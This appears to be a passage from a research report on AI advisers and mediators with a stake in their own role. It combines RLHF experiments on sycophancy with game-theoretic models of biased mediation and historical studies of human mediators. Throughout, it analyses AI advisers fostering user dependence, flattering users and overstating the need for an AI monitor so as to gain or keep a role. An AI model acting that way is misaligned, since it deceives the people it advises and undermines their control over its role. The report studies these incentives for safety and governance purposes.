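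Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a larger Llama model at Meta to attract heart reactions, which users had left on about 0.1% of messages. In a test with real users, they compared three versions that gave this goal different weights, each on at least a million prompts. The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 4%. The aggressive version received 28% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

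The model also began to end conversations. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the aggressive version, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the model learned to say it too. Rewarding approval therefore does not automatically make a model seek more use. Rewarding a model when users come back would come closer to giving it an interest in a larger role, and Han and colleagues list retention and trust among the signals to explore next.

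### How well the assumptions hold

Oberman assumes that building dependence lowers approval now. Several studies suggest that it may leave approval unchanged or even raise it. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries compare models without knowing which was which. Training a model on people's preferences made it 0.50 points more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) on a ten-point scale, and 0.63 points more inclined to act like a friend. People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after Kirk and colleagues accounted for reply length.

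Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In an experiment with hypothetical scenarios, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophancy raised the rated quality of a response and how likely people said they were to return. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found above-average approval for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that risked distorting users' beliefs or taking over their decisions. If dependence-building messages win more approval immediately, even an adviser that gave no weight to future approval would send them, and memory resets wouldn't remove the incentive.

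Professional negotiators may react differently, since the rate of hearts in Meta's test rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, specific and tailored content predicted high ratings about twice as strongly as sycophancy did. An adviser that left out the quota calculation would probably lose approval, while one that added a compliment to a complete answer might not.

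The assumption that approval rises with reliance has weaker support. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But satisfied users might give more hearts and stay active even if reliance does not increase approval.

The model also leaves out learning. Reliance depends only on how strongly messages build dependence, not on whether the advice turned out well. Oberman chose this so that the guarantees hold even for worthless advice. In the driving example, however, reliance grows because the directions are good. If plain answers built reliance as fast as flattering ones, the adviser would have no reason to give worse answers, but reliance would still grow. The model also excludes clients who use advice to form a different plan, such as a negotiator who sees a low proposed quota, suspects that fish stocks have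 fallen and orders a new survey.

Clients may also learn to distrust an adviser. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people who notice flattery restrict the chatbot to practical tasks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that the appeal of a friend-like AI wore off over a month of use, and that users resisted very strong versions. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), by contrast, a sycophantic AI changed where people wanted to seek advice early on, and the effect lasted all three weeks. None of these patterns looks much like the steady growth in Oberman's equation.

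Rival advisers could weaken the incentive to build reliance, because clients might leave before the adviser benefits. If a client has a 5% chance each round of leaving for a rival, an adviser with *g* = 0.95 should value the next round at only 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. That is below the threshold of 0.909, so building reliance is no longer worthwhile. But competition could strengthen the incentive if clients who rely on an adviser are less likely to leave, because each message that builds dependence would also protect the future approval that the adviser would lose if the client left.

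Competition can also change what the messages contain. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models on simulated audiences' choices between competing messages. In one sales test, the trained model won about 56% of its contests against the untrained version, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The increase is small in absolute terms, but misbehaviour rose in most of their other tests too.

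Most of these training experiments used simulated users, which are imperfect substitutes for people. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o hold conversations in the role of each of their participants. It picked the same favourite model as the real person in 32% of trials, compared with 25% expected from guessing. By comparison, people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

### Two parties instead of one

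Oberman's model has a single client. The extension below, to two negotiating parties, is not from that paper. It reuses the numbers from the worked example.

Suppose the two states share a mediator. If each state rates it separately, the mediator faces the original problem twice and the thresholds stay the same. If it gains only when both states follow its advice, it has much less reason to start building reliance. It gains nothing from a message that builds reliance in the northern state while the southern state ignores it. If the north does not yet rely on the mediator, the message is worth sending only once the south follows more than 53% of the advice. A mediator that started from zero with both states would lose more than it gained by building reliance.

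If each state had its own adviser, slightly worse advice to the northern state could lead it to make a concession to the south, so the northern negotiators would have more reason to notice and object. If this doubled the cost of a dependence-building message to 0.2, the adviser would no longer gain by sending one at *g* = 0.95. This protection would be weaker if both states used the same model, because equally weakened advice might leave neither at a disadvantage.

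Requiring two signatures also slows irreversible steering. Suppose a permanent clause would give an AI system control of the quota, and each state independently follows 5% of the advice. The chance that both accept the clause in the same round is 0.25%, or about 12% over 50 rounds, compared with 92% for a state deciding alone. But an argument that persuades one negotiator may well persuade the other, and the more their decisions coincide, the closer the risk comes to 92%. Once both have signed, the system stays in use even if neither state still trusts its advice.

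## When do parties believe a mediator that has a stake?

Two states that know their mediator would gain from a standing AI review can ask whether it would have recommended the review without that stake. Game theorists analyse such advice as cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't in themselves make the sender better or worse off. A listener learns from cheap talk only if the speaker would have had reason to say something else had the facts been different.

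Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, showed that parties should sometimes choose a mediator that has an interest in the terms. In Kydd's model, a party ignores a neutral mediator's warning that the other side will fight, but may believe the same warning from a mediator that is on its side. In a longer working version with the same title, Kydd (2002) also asks why the other party would accept such a mediator.

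### A mediator that only wants peace

In the model, one state (the holder) has 60% of a territory worth 1 in total, and another (the challenger) wants more of it. If they fight, the holder has a 40% chance of winning everything, and the war costs it 0.3. The challenger's cost of fighting is between 0 and 0.4, and only the challenger knows it. A challenger with a cost below 0.2 is called resolute, because it would rather fight than leave the holder with 60%. One with a higher cost is called weak. At the start, the two types are equally likely.

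The mediator's own evidence about the challenger is right 60% of the time. Evidence of weakness raises the probability that the challenger is weak from 0.5 to 0.6, and evidence of resolve lowers it to 0.4. The mediator reports to the holder, truthfully or not. The holder then proposes a division, and the challenger accepts it or fights.

A holder that has heard nothing it believes proposes to keep 45%. If it believes a report of weakness, it asks for 50%, and if it believes a report of resolve, it asks for only about 42%. Kydd's formulas then give these risks of war:

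| Mediator's evidence | Risk if it reports weakness | Risk if it reports resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger is probably weak | 20% | 3.3% |
| Challenger is probably resolute | 30% | 5% |

A mediator that only wants to prevent war would report resolve in both cases. The holder can work this out, so it ignores the report even when it is true and asks for 45%, as it would have without the report.

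### How much bias makes a mediator credible

Kydd measures bias by *m*, the mediator's gain for each unit of territory that the holder keeps. A neutral mediator has *m* = 0. If war also lowers the mediator's payoff by 0.3, a mediator with *m* = 1 wants exactly what the holder wants.

Suppose the mediator finds evidence of weakness. Reporting it honestly raises the holder's expected share, counting its chance of winning a war, by about 0.064. It also raises the risk of war by 16.7 percentage points, which lowers the mediator's payoff by 0.05. The mediator therefore benefits from honesty only if 0.064*m* is greater than 0.05, or *m* is above 0.78.

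If the mediator finds evidence of resolve, hiding it would raise the holder's expected share by about 0.054 and the risk of war by 25 percentage points. That added risk is a loss of 0.075 for the mediator, so it stays honest only if *m* is below 1.38. Above that level, the mediator cares more about the territory than the holder does and would push the holder into demands the holder would think too risky.

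The holder can therefore believe both reports when *m* is between 0.78 and 1.38. A mediator is credible if it would have told the holder to ask for more had the evidence supported that.

A mediator that is believed doesn't always make war less likely. With these figures, an honest and credible mediator leaves the overall risk of war at 12.5%, the same as with no mediator, because it sometimes encourages the holder to demand more. If the challenger's possible costs run up to 0.7, so that the challenger is more likely to be weak, the mediator lowers the risk from 29% to 21%. If they run only up to 0.3, the holder would have conceded enough without a mediator, and the mediator raises the risk from zero to 3.3%. Kydd argues that mediators mostly get involved in disputes where neither side is conceding much, and that their reports help in those disputes or at least do no harm.

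### The Falklands and Kosovo

Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to mediate between Argentina and Britain. Haig sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight and that the United States would support it. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig favored Britain, so he would have had reason to give it even if it had been false.

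In 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia over its treatment of the Kosovo Albanians, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević. According to a Russian source, the Russians warned Milošević to take the threat of a ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Serbia believed the warning because Russia was on its side and would have been glad to report that NATO was bluffing.

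The cases fit the model, but they also differ in other ways. Serbia had already been bombed for weeks, while Argentina had only seen Britain send a fleet. Kydd also cites Andrew Stigler, who argued against this reading that Russia was no longer aligned with Milošević and that the invasion threat did not matter much. If Stigler is right, Kosovo is not an example of the mechanism.

Haig's failure also suggests why good mediators are rare. His long association with British officials helped him judge whether Britain would fight, but it made Argentina doubt him.

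### Why accept a mediator on the other side?

A resolute challenger has good reason to accept a mediator that favours the holder, because only such a mediator can convince the holder that the challenger will fight. Kydd argues that NATO wanted a mediator close to Serbia for this reason.

A weak challenger has more to fear from mediation than a resolute one, because an honest mediator may expose it. But if only weak challengers refused mediation, refusing would reveal their weakness. If a weak challenger accepts, there is still a 40% chance that the mediator's evidence wrongly makes it look resolute. Both kinds of challenger therefore accept.

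This works only if the holder would treat a refusal as a sign of weakness. The holder might instead think that a state that refuses mediation expects to do well in a war, and then every challenger would want to refuse. Kydd's working paper relies on a social norm to rule that out, and the published version omits the acceptance stage from its model.

### Replies from other theorists

Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, built a similar model and concluded that impartial mediators generally outperform biased ones. Much of the disagreement arises because the two models define "impartial" differently. Kydd's neutral mediator doesn't care how the parties divide the territory, while Rauchhaus's impartial mediator prefers a division between the two settlements under discussion. Such a mediator may dislike an unnecessary concession enough to admit that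 the challenger is weak.

*When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) studies a mediator with a different task, persuading each party that it can trust the other to cooperate, and comes closer to Rauchhaus's position. In a single round, a mediator can do this credibly only if it cares about the issue, prefers a moderate outcome and isn't too averse to conflict. A mediator that leans toward one party fails, and so does one that only wants cooperation. Whether leaning toward one party helps therefore depends on what the mediator has to convey, but a mediator that cares only about reaching a deal fails in both of Kydd's models.

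Some useful information doesn't concern either party's resolve. Kydd suggests that a neutral expert could credibly tell both parties about the likely effects of an agreement, if neither already knows them. In the fishery talks, a forecast of the cod stock would be one example. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) model a mediator that meets each party privately, helps it gradually discover what a settlement is worth to it, and proposes terms. In their model, this procedure always lets the parties reach an efficient settlement, which a mediator cannot achieve in a single step.

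### Where the mediator's information comes from

Kydd assumes that the mediator has evidence of its own. In *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) ask what happens if the mediator's only information comes from the parties.

In one example, the challenger's cost of war is either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. The holder's cost is 0.1, and its chance of winning is *p*. The holder can demand *p* + 0.1, which either kind of challenger accepts, or *p* + 0.5, which only the high-cost kind accepts. The larger demand yields *p* + 0.2 on average, more than the *p* + 0.1 from the smaller one, so the holder makes it and runs a 50% risk of war.

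A mediator could remove the risk by finding out the challenger's cost and telling the holder. But a high-cost challenger gets a settlement 0.4 better if it passes for a low-cost one, so it lies to a credible mediator for the same reason it would lie to the holder.

Fey and Ramsay prove that this holds much more generally. It applies when the parties are unsure of each other's costs or resolve, each can still choose war over any proposed deal, and the mediator has no information source of its own. The parties could then reach any mediated outcome by talking directly, whatever the mediator's preferences are. Fey and Ramsay cite other researchers who found different results when the parties have private information about who would win.

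The result is discouraging for an AI mediator that relies on interviews with bargaining parties who gain from overstating their resolve. It does not apply to a mediator with independent evidence. Fey and Ramsay give the example of Robert Gates, who brought American intelligence and war game results to India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis.

An AI system that tracks fishing boats by satellite would also have evidence that comes from neither state. This is a legitimate argument for giving a mediator monitoring duties, but an adviser with a role interest could use the same argument to get a post that nobody needs.

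### A mediator that commits to a plan

In *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, Salamanca also criticises Kydd for treating the mediator's information as given. Haig, for example, presumably became convinced of British resolve by talking to the British government. In Salamanca's model, the mediator questions an informed party in private and then makes a recommendation to the party that has to decide. The mediator follows a plan that both parties know in advance and that may be deliberately imprecise.

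*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes an example by Roger Myerson that shows why imprecision can help communication. The sender has a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time, and sends it in only one of two possible situations. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver knows which situation it is, but if it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. The sender is willing to communicate this way, but communication would be impossible with a reliable messenger.

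In Salamanca's model, which party the mediator favours makes no difference for most parameter values. It does matter when the parties' interests diverge strongly but the informed party is unlikely to have a reason to lie. In that case, a mediator that favours the deciding party can be effective, while one that favours the informed party protects that party by passing on no information.

The contrast with Kydd arises largely because Salamanca's mediator is committed to following the plan, while Kydd's chooses its words after seeing the evidence. An AI mediator could come closer to Salamanca's than a person could, if both states were able to inspect its rule and prevent changes to it. A general-purpose chatbot that writes each answer afresh is more like Kydd's mediator.

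### Adding a role interest to Kydd's model

The models above don't include mediators that gain when the terms keep them in use, although Kydd suggests in a working paper that paid mediators might stay honest to be hired again. From here on, the applications of the published models are this report's own.

Suppose an AI mediator's owner gets a monitoring contract worth 0.1 if the parties sign any agreement, and nothing if they fight. If the mediator acts on its owner's gain, this has the same effect in Kydd's formulas as raising its cost of war from 0.3 to 0.4. Both limits on bias rise by a third:

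| What the owner gains | Effective cost of war to the mediator | The holder can believe it if *m* is between |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.78 and 1.38 |
| 0.1 from any agreement | 0.4 | 1.04 and 1.85 |
| 0.1 if the conflict continues | 0.2 | 0.52 and 0.92 |

The holder could believe a mediator with *m* = 1 if there were no contract. The contract makes a signed agreement worth more to that mediator, so it would report resolve whatever its evidence was, and the holder would stop believing its reports.

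But the contract makes a mediator with *m* = 1.5 credible. Without the contract, this mediator is so partisan that it would urge the holder to take excessive risks. The prospect of losing the contract restrains it. A neutral mediator is not credible with or without the contract.

The last row describes a vendor that earns more while the conflict goes on. In that case, a mediator with *m* = 1 is too willing to report weakness. Kydd's model covers a mediator that loses less than others if the talks fail, but not one that gains from prolonging the conflict.

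In all these cases the mediator is reporting on the challenger's resolve, and being credible about that doesn't make it credible about its own role. The northern fishing state can trust a mediator that favours it to say whether the south would walk out. But that favour gives the north no reason to trust the mediator on whether the treaty needs an AI monitor, because both states would pay for the monitor and the mediator's owner would profit.

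Some claims concern both a peace agreement and the mediator's own role, such as "the south will not sign without an AI monitor". If the north believes this, an agreement becomes more likely and the mediator gets a post, so its interest in peace and its interest in a larger role both give it a reason to make the claim.

The north can ask the south directly, though. If neither state wants to pay for a monitor, both gain from saying so, and each can readily believe the other. Direct talk is less reliable if the south does want to watch the north's boats, since it may exaggerate how much it cares.

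### How far the states can trust advice about the adviser's role

When an adviser favors a somewhat larger role for itself than the parties do, they can still learn something from its advice. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, provide the standard model for a speaker and listener whose interests partly coincide. They prove that the speaker can credibly convey only a range that contains the truth, and can convey more when their preferences are closer.

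To apply their model, we can put the adviser's possible roles on a scale from 0 (no further role) to 1 (running the whole allocation). The best role for the states is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and only the adviser knows where it is. The states want that role, while the adviser wants *b* more. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the role chosen and the role it wants. An adviser that shares the states' goal but also gains 0.2 per unit of role would want 0.1 more than the best role, so its *b* is 0.1.

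The states might try to correct for this by subtracting 0.1 from whatever figure the adviser gives. But an adviser that expects this will add another 0.1. If the states then subtract 0.2, it will add 0.2, and so on until the figures mean nothing.

Coarser advice avoids this problem. At *b* = 0.1, the adviser can credibly send two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The states respond by choosing the middle of the reported range, a role of 0.15 or 0.65. Suppose the best role is 0.25, so the adviser wants 0.35. Saying "below" gets it 0.15, which is 0.20 too little, while saying "above" gets it 0.65, which is 0.30 too much. It therefore tells the truth, because the two responses are so far apart that even a small exaggeration would overshoot what it wants.

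If the dividing line were at 0.5, the adviser would sometimes lie. If its best role were 0.45, for example, it would want 0.55. The states would give it a role of 0.25 if it said "below 0.5" and 0.75 if it said "above 0.5". Since 0.75 is closer to 0.55, it would say "above 0.5", which is false. Only a line at 0.3 makes the adviser indifferent at the line and truthful on both sides.

For other values of *b*, these are the most detailed messages that the states can believe:

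| Extra role the adviser wants (*b*) | Credible ranges for the best role |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0–0.04, 0.04–0.16, 0.16–0.36, 0.36–0.64, 0.64–1 |
| 0.05 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 |
| 0.1 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 |
| 0.2 | 0–0.1, 0.1–1 |
| 0.25 or more | None |

The lower ranges are always narrower, so advice to use the adviser less is more precise than advice to use it more. At *b* = 0.1, states that hear "below 0.3" choose a role at most 0.15 away from the best one, while states that hear "above 0.3" could be off by up to 0.35.

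At *b* = 0.25, no dividing line works. Wherever the states drew it, an adviser whose best role lay just below the line would still say "above". If the states moved the line down to allow for this, the same thing would happen at the new line, and so on until the lower range disappeared and the states learned nothing from the advice. In the extreme case, an adviser that cared only about its role would give the same advice whatever the facts were, like the mediator that only wants peace.

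Independent information may not solve the problem. Moreno de Barreda (2010) extended Crawford and Sobel's model by giving the listener its own imperfect source of information. The expert may then give less informative advice, and in many settings the listener's own source doesn't make up for the loss. A state that commissions its own study of how much monitoring it needs could therefore end up knowing less overall.

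### Advisers that don't plan around the discount

The argument so far assumes that the adviser anticipates how the states will interpret its advice. A language model that has picked up a preference for AI solutions from its training text may not. If its recommendations are always 0.1 too high and the states have measured this bias, they can subtract 0.1.

In Randall Calvert's model of political advice, which Kydd contrasts with his own, advisers recommend each course of action with fixed probabilities and do not try to manipulate anyone. A decision maker can learn a great deal from such an adviser when it recommends something against its known bias. An AI adviser that usually favours AI monitors but advises against one in the fishery treaty has probably found a strong reason not to use one.

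Subtracting 0.1 to correct for the model's exaggeration could stop working after its owner retrains it. Suppose the owner keeps whichever version gets the most use. Among users who subtract 0.1, a version that overstates by 0.2 will get more use than one that overstates by 0.1. Selection could then bring back the exaggeration even if no version reasons about its users.

In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik finds that advisers who face a penalty for lying inflate their claims and reveal only part of what they know. Training a model to avoid falsehoods might act as such a penalty. It could discourage the model from giving a false estimate of the cod stock, but it would do much less to stop it from leaving the fixed quota off a list of options, because every statement on the list could be true.

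### When a stake in future use makes an adviser more truthful

An adviser that hopes for more work later also risks losing that work if it exaggerates. Take the adviser that gains 0.2 per unit of role, and suppose the states believe its exact figures until they catch it exaggerating. Overstating the best role by 0.1 brings it a net gain of 0.01. If the states catch it, it loses future roles totaling 1 unit, which are worth 0.2 to it. Exaggerating therefore benefits the adviser only if the chance of being caught is below 5%.

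An adviser that gained 1 per unit of role would want to overstate by 0.5, for a net gain of 0.25. It would risk losing 1, so it would be deterred only if the chance of that loss were at least 25%. The gain from exaggerating grows with the square of the role interest, while the possible loss grows only in proportion to it. The prospect of future work therefore restrains an adviser with a weak role interest better than one with a strong role interest.

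Kydd finds that a mediator's wish to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome a limited amount of bias. In a model by Wojciech Olszewski, which Blume and colleagues summarise, a speaker who cares enough about seeming honest reveals everything. The model assumes that some speakers always tell the truth and that the listener has some information to compare with what it hears. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues expect democracies to be more credible mediators because their media are more likely to uncover a deception.

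The parties must be able to discover the exaggeration, which is often difficult in mediation. Kydd points out that if a holder lowers its demand and avoids war, nobody learns whether the challenger would have accepted the higher demand. It is just as hard to tell that an AI monitor was unneeded. The prospect of future work therefore gives an adviser much more reason to be accurate about next year's cod stock, which the states will eventually measure, than about whether they need the adviser.

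### When the parties don't know about the stake

States that suspect nothing will act on the adviser's exact figures, and the adviser gets the role it wants. These states can still do better than suspicious ones, because suspicion removes most of the detail in the adviser's advice along with its small exaggeration. At *b* = 0.1, the average squared error is about 0.009 for unsuspecting states, 0.031 for states that know about the stake and rely only on "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and 0.083 for states with no advice.

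States could get the same low error by letting the adviser choose its own role, but only if they are sure that *b* is small. At *b* = 0.5, acting on the adviser's figures gives an average squared error of 0.167, twice the error with no advice. An adviser with a large stake would also have good reason to claim that its stake is small. The calculation assumes that the adviser knows the best role exactly and that a role that is too large does no lasting damage.

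States may also suspect that an adviser has a stake without being certain. Suppose a standing monitor is worthwhile in 30% of disputes. Half of all AI advisers have no stake and always give the right advice, while the other half always recommend a monitor, and the states cannot tell which kind they have. Advisers will then recommend a monitor in 65% of disputes, and that recommendation will be right only 46% of the time. If an unneeded monitor is as harmful as the lack of a needed one, the states should reject the recommendation, even though half of the advisers are honest. Only honest advisers ever advise against a monitor, so the states can always follow that advice.

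John Morgan and Phillip Stocken found a related asymmetry in a version of Crawford and Sobel's model in which the listener is unsure of the speaker's bias. Blume and colleagues report that an unbiased speaker can then convey low values exactly, but not high ones. An honest adviser could therefore be precise when recommending a small role for itself, but would have trouble convincing the states that they need it to play a large one.

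A hidden stake has a different effect in Kydd's model. Suppose the holder trusts a mediator with *m* = 1 and doesn't know that the mediator's owner will get a contract worth 0.1 from any agreement. The mediator always reports resolve, so the holder always asks for about 42% of the territory. The risk of war falls from 12.5% to 4.2%, but the holder does slightly worse than it would with no mediator. If the holder found out about the contract, it would ignore the mediator and ask for 45% again, and the risk of war would return to 12.5%.

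## What happened when human mediators had interests of their own?

Governments that mediate other people's disputes usually want something for themselves. In *International Mediation*, Zartman and Touval (1985) drew on eight case studies, from Soviet mediation between India and Pakistan to the work of the Red Cross, and concluded that mediators step in because they expect to gain. Lee quotes a blunter statement that Touval made elsewhere: "Mediators, like brokers, are in it for profit."

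Some of a mediator's gains are defensive, because a war between two allies weakens the alliance or gives a rival power an opening. Others come from the act of mediating, as when Algeria helped free the American hostages in Iran in 1981, apparently hoping for American goodwill in its dispute with Morocco.

Zartman and Touval also describe something very close to a role interest. A mediator can increase its influence by "making each party dependent upon the mediator" whenever that party wants something from the other, or by becoming the guarantor of the agreement. It is also likely to prefer terms that let it keep "a say" in the parties' relations. When the Soviet Union mediated between India and Pakistan in 1966, one of its aims was to set a precedent that would justify getting involved in the region again.

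The evidence for these motives is historical interpretation. Zartman and Touval also assume that nobody would take on the burden and risk of mediating without an interest in the outcome, which makes a counterexample hard to imagine. And the parties may want the mediator to stay, since they often accept mediation because they expect the mediator to stand behind the agreement if the other side cheats.

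*Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation* (Zartman, 2008) describes the mediator's "ultimate challenge" as cultivating the parties' sense that they need an agreement and the mediator's help. This is good advice when the parties underestimate how much their conflict is hurting them, but a mediator with a stake in being involved would be just as eager to follow it when they don't.

### Do biased mediators get better results?

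Statistical studies have mostly examined bias toward one party, because a mediator's past support for that party is easier to measure than a hope of future work. Burcu Savun's *Information, Bias, and Mediation Success* (2008) tested Kydd's theory that a party believes a mediator who is on its side. She found that biased mediators succeeded more often than unbiased ones, and that what the mediator knew also mattered. Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels, in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation*, make a similar case for experienced diplomats who know the combatants well.

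Isak Svensson studied civil wars, where the two sides are less alike. A settlement gives rebels recognition and power, and the government fears that they will misuse both. *Research on Bias in Mediation* (Svensson, 2013) reviews this work and argues that rebels can ease this fear by accepting a mediator that favours the government. In Svensson's 2007 study, government-biased mediators made a settlement more likely, while rebel-biased ones had no significant effect.

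Svensson then looked at what the agreements contained. A neutral mediator mainly wants the war to end, according to *Who Brings Which Peace?* (Svensson, 2009), so it has a reason to hurry the parties into a weaker agreement. The fishery example distinguished this preference for any deal over none from bias toward one side. A biased mediator also wants to protect the side it favors, so it takes more care over the terms. Biased mediators' agreements were more likely to include power sharing, justice provisions and security guarantees from a third party.

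Svensson treats these provisions as signs of quality because earlier research links them to lasting peace. But a security guarantee also creates a job for an outsider, who is sometimes the mediator. We can't tell from a count of such clauses whether a mediator is protecting the side it favors or wants the job.

Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, takes the opposite view, that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. Beber's evidence is qualitative, so it doesn't cancel out Savun's statistical result. Menninga (2024), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, points out that almost half of mediation efforts in civil wars between 1989 and 2005 involved several mediators, whose biases can offset each other.

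| Study | Disputes | What counts as bias | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savun | Between states, where the mediator mainly passed on information | Difference in the mediator's conflict history, trade and alliances with each side | Biased mediators succeeded more often |
| Svensson, on reaching a deal | Civil wars, 1989–2003 | Past support for the government or the rebels | Only government-biased mediators made a deal more likely |
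| Svensson, on the terms | 124 peace agreements, 1989–2004 | Past support for either side | Biased mediators brought more guarantees and power sharing |
| Lee | 294 attempts between states, 1945–1999 | Difference in how closely the mediator's alliances match each side's | No significant effect of bias |
| Menninga | Civil wars, 1989–2005 | Whether the mediators include friends of both sides | Small balanced teams reached agreement more often |

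### Why the studies disagree

The measures can classify the same mediator differently. In 1995, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and the United States mediated a border conflict between Ecuador and Peru. They were fully impartial by Lee's measure, because their alliances were as similar to Ecuador's as to Peru's. But Argentina secretly sold weapons to Ecuador that year, so a measure based on military support would have classified it as favoring Ecuador.

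The studies also cover different kinds of mediation. Savun left out mediators that used threats or rewards, while Lee included them. A mediator friendly to one side may be good at passing on believable warnings but no better than others at paying for a settlement. Svensson's result depends on governments and rebels having different fears, so it may not apply to two states with equal standing, such as those in the fishery dispute.

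Lee's study comes closest to separating bias from interest. It used a statistical model that predicts first whether the parties accept mediation and then how it ends. The parties accepted 236 of the 294 attempts. Of those, 63% made no difference, 13% brought a ceasefire, 19% a partial settlement and 6% a full one. Impartiality had no significant effect on acceptance or success, but the mediator's interest raised the chances of both.

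But "interest" here means how closely the mediator's alliances resemble those of the two parties. Lee scores the resemblance with each party and adds the two scores. Impartiality is the negative of the gap between the scores, so a perfectly even-handed mediator gets zero. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.5, interest is 1.4 and impartiality is −0.4.

Lee argues that the total of interest and impartiality predicts success best. This total is always twice the lower of the mediator's scores with the two parties (1.0 in the example), because subtracting the difference between the scores removes the amount by which the higher exceeds the lower. Lee's measure therefore rates a mediator by its weaker relationship. When Pakistan tried to mediate between Egypt and Britain in 1953, it scored 0.96 with Egypt but −0.29 with Britain. Its total of −0.59 was the lowest of all, and the attempt failed.

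The results suggest that it helps to be close to both parties. They say nothing about a mediator that gains from being kept on.

Mediators don't end up in conflicts at random. Beber argues that the mediators most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to step in. Svensson reports that insiders, such as religious leaders from the country at war, raise the chance of a settlement but tend to take on the easiest conflicts. Their success rate would therefore make them look effective even if they contributed nothing.

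Insiders do have an advantage because, as Svensson notes, they must go on living with the parties afterwards and so have a strong reason not to get caught lying. The prospect of future work can restrain an adviser with a role interest in the same way.

### Agreements that weaken after the mediator leaves

The closest human evidence on dependence comes from Kyle Beardsley's *Agreement without Peace?* (2008), which examined international crises from 1918 to 2001. According to Pospieszna and Schneider's (2011) summary, mediation made a formal agreement more likely and lowered the risk of renewed conflict for the first few years, but in the long run peace was more likely to break down after mediated crises than after unmediated ones.

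Beardsley's explanation is that mediators can create artificial incentives. Suppose an outside power offers two states aid worth 10 a year each if they sign a treaty that, without the aid, would leave each 4 a year worse off than fighting on. Both sign, but if the aid stops, both would be better off without the treaty.

*Using the Right Tool for the Job* (Beardsley, 2013) illustrates the danger with Rwanda. Outside pressure and the promise of a peacekeeping force produced the Arusha Accords of 1993. The mediators then became less involved, the force arrived late and weaker than expected, and Hutu extremists used the gap to establish their dominance before the genocide of 1994. In Aceh, Indonesia, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari could not reward or punish anyone. He helped the parties reach a settlement that Beardsley considers better suited to lasting peace, but they were already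 willing to settle.

Consistent with this account, Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006) found in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* that mediators who used rewards and threats were the most effective at getting a formal agreement, while those who only helped the parties communicate did most to reduce tension afterwards. Social Science Space, summarising Beardsley's later book, reports that the trade-off between early and lasting peace is sharpest under heavy pressure, and that groups of mediators do relatively poorly at securing long-term peace. Menninga's balanced teams may therefore be better at getting agreements signed than at making them last.

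Mediators could produce this pattern without making any agreement worse, if they take the harder cases and their help is temporary. Suppose easy disputes flare up again at a rate of 4% a year and hard ones at 10%, and that mediators take only hard ones and cut the risk to 3% while they stay. Mediated disputes would then flare up less often than the rest at first, and more often once the mediators had left. Hard cases alone would not explain the pattern, because mediated agreements should then do worse from the start, and they don't.

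For disputes between states, the assumption that mediators get the hard cases is doubtful. Lee found that states were more likely to accept mediation when hostility was low. In a project report, Svensson writes that parties to civil wars accept mediation only in the most costly conflicts, but that this doesn't hold between states. An earlier study, *Politics by Means Other than War* (Beardsley, 2006), found that mediation occurred when the bargaining problems were manageable, or when the parties had devious reasons for accepting it, such as playing for time. The devious cases offer another explanation for the later breakdowns, because a state that signs to gain time to rearm will keep the peace for a few years and then break it, whatever the mediator did.

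Beardsley's findings are reasonable evidence that agreements can come to depend on outside support, though not proof that mediation caused the later breakdowns. They are not evidence of self-serving mediation, because the mediators in Beardsley's account do harm by losing interest and leaving, whereas a mediator with an interest in keeping its role would try to stay. If it did stay, the agreement might hold for decades and count as a success in a study of how long peace lasts, even if the parties had kept using a mediator they didn't need.

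### Mediators as guarantors

Many parties do need a third party to stay after they sign a treaty. Walter, in *Committing to Peace* (2002), found that negotiations to end civil wars almost always failed unless an outsider enforced or verified the transition that followed. With such help they almost always succeeded, whatever the combatants' aims, ideology or ethnicity. Outside help matters because one side has to disarm first, and it then can't punish the other for cheating. A mediator that proposes itself as guarantor could therefore be giving the best advice available.

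Three settlements gave the United States, which had mediated them, a continuing role. They offer more detail on motive than the statistics do.

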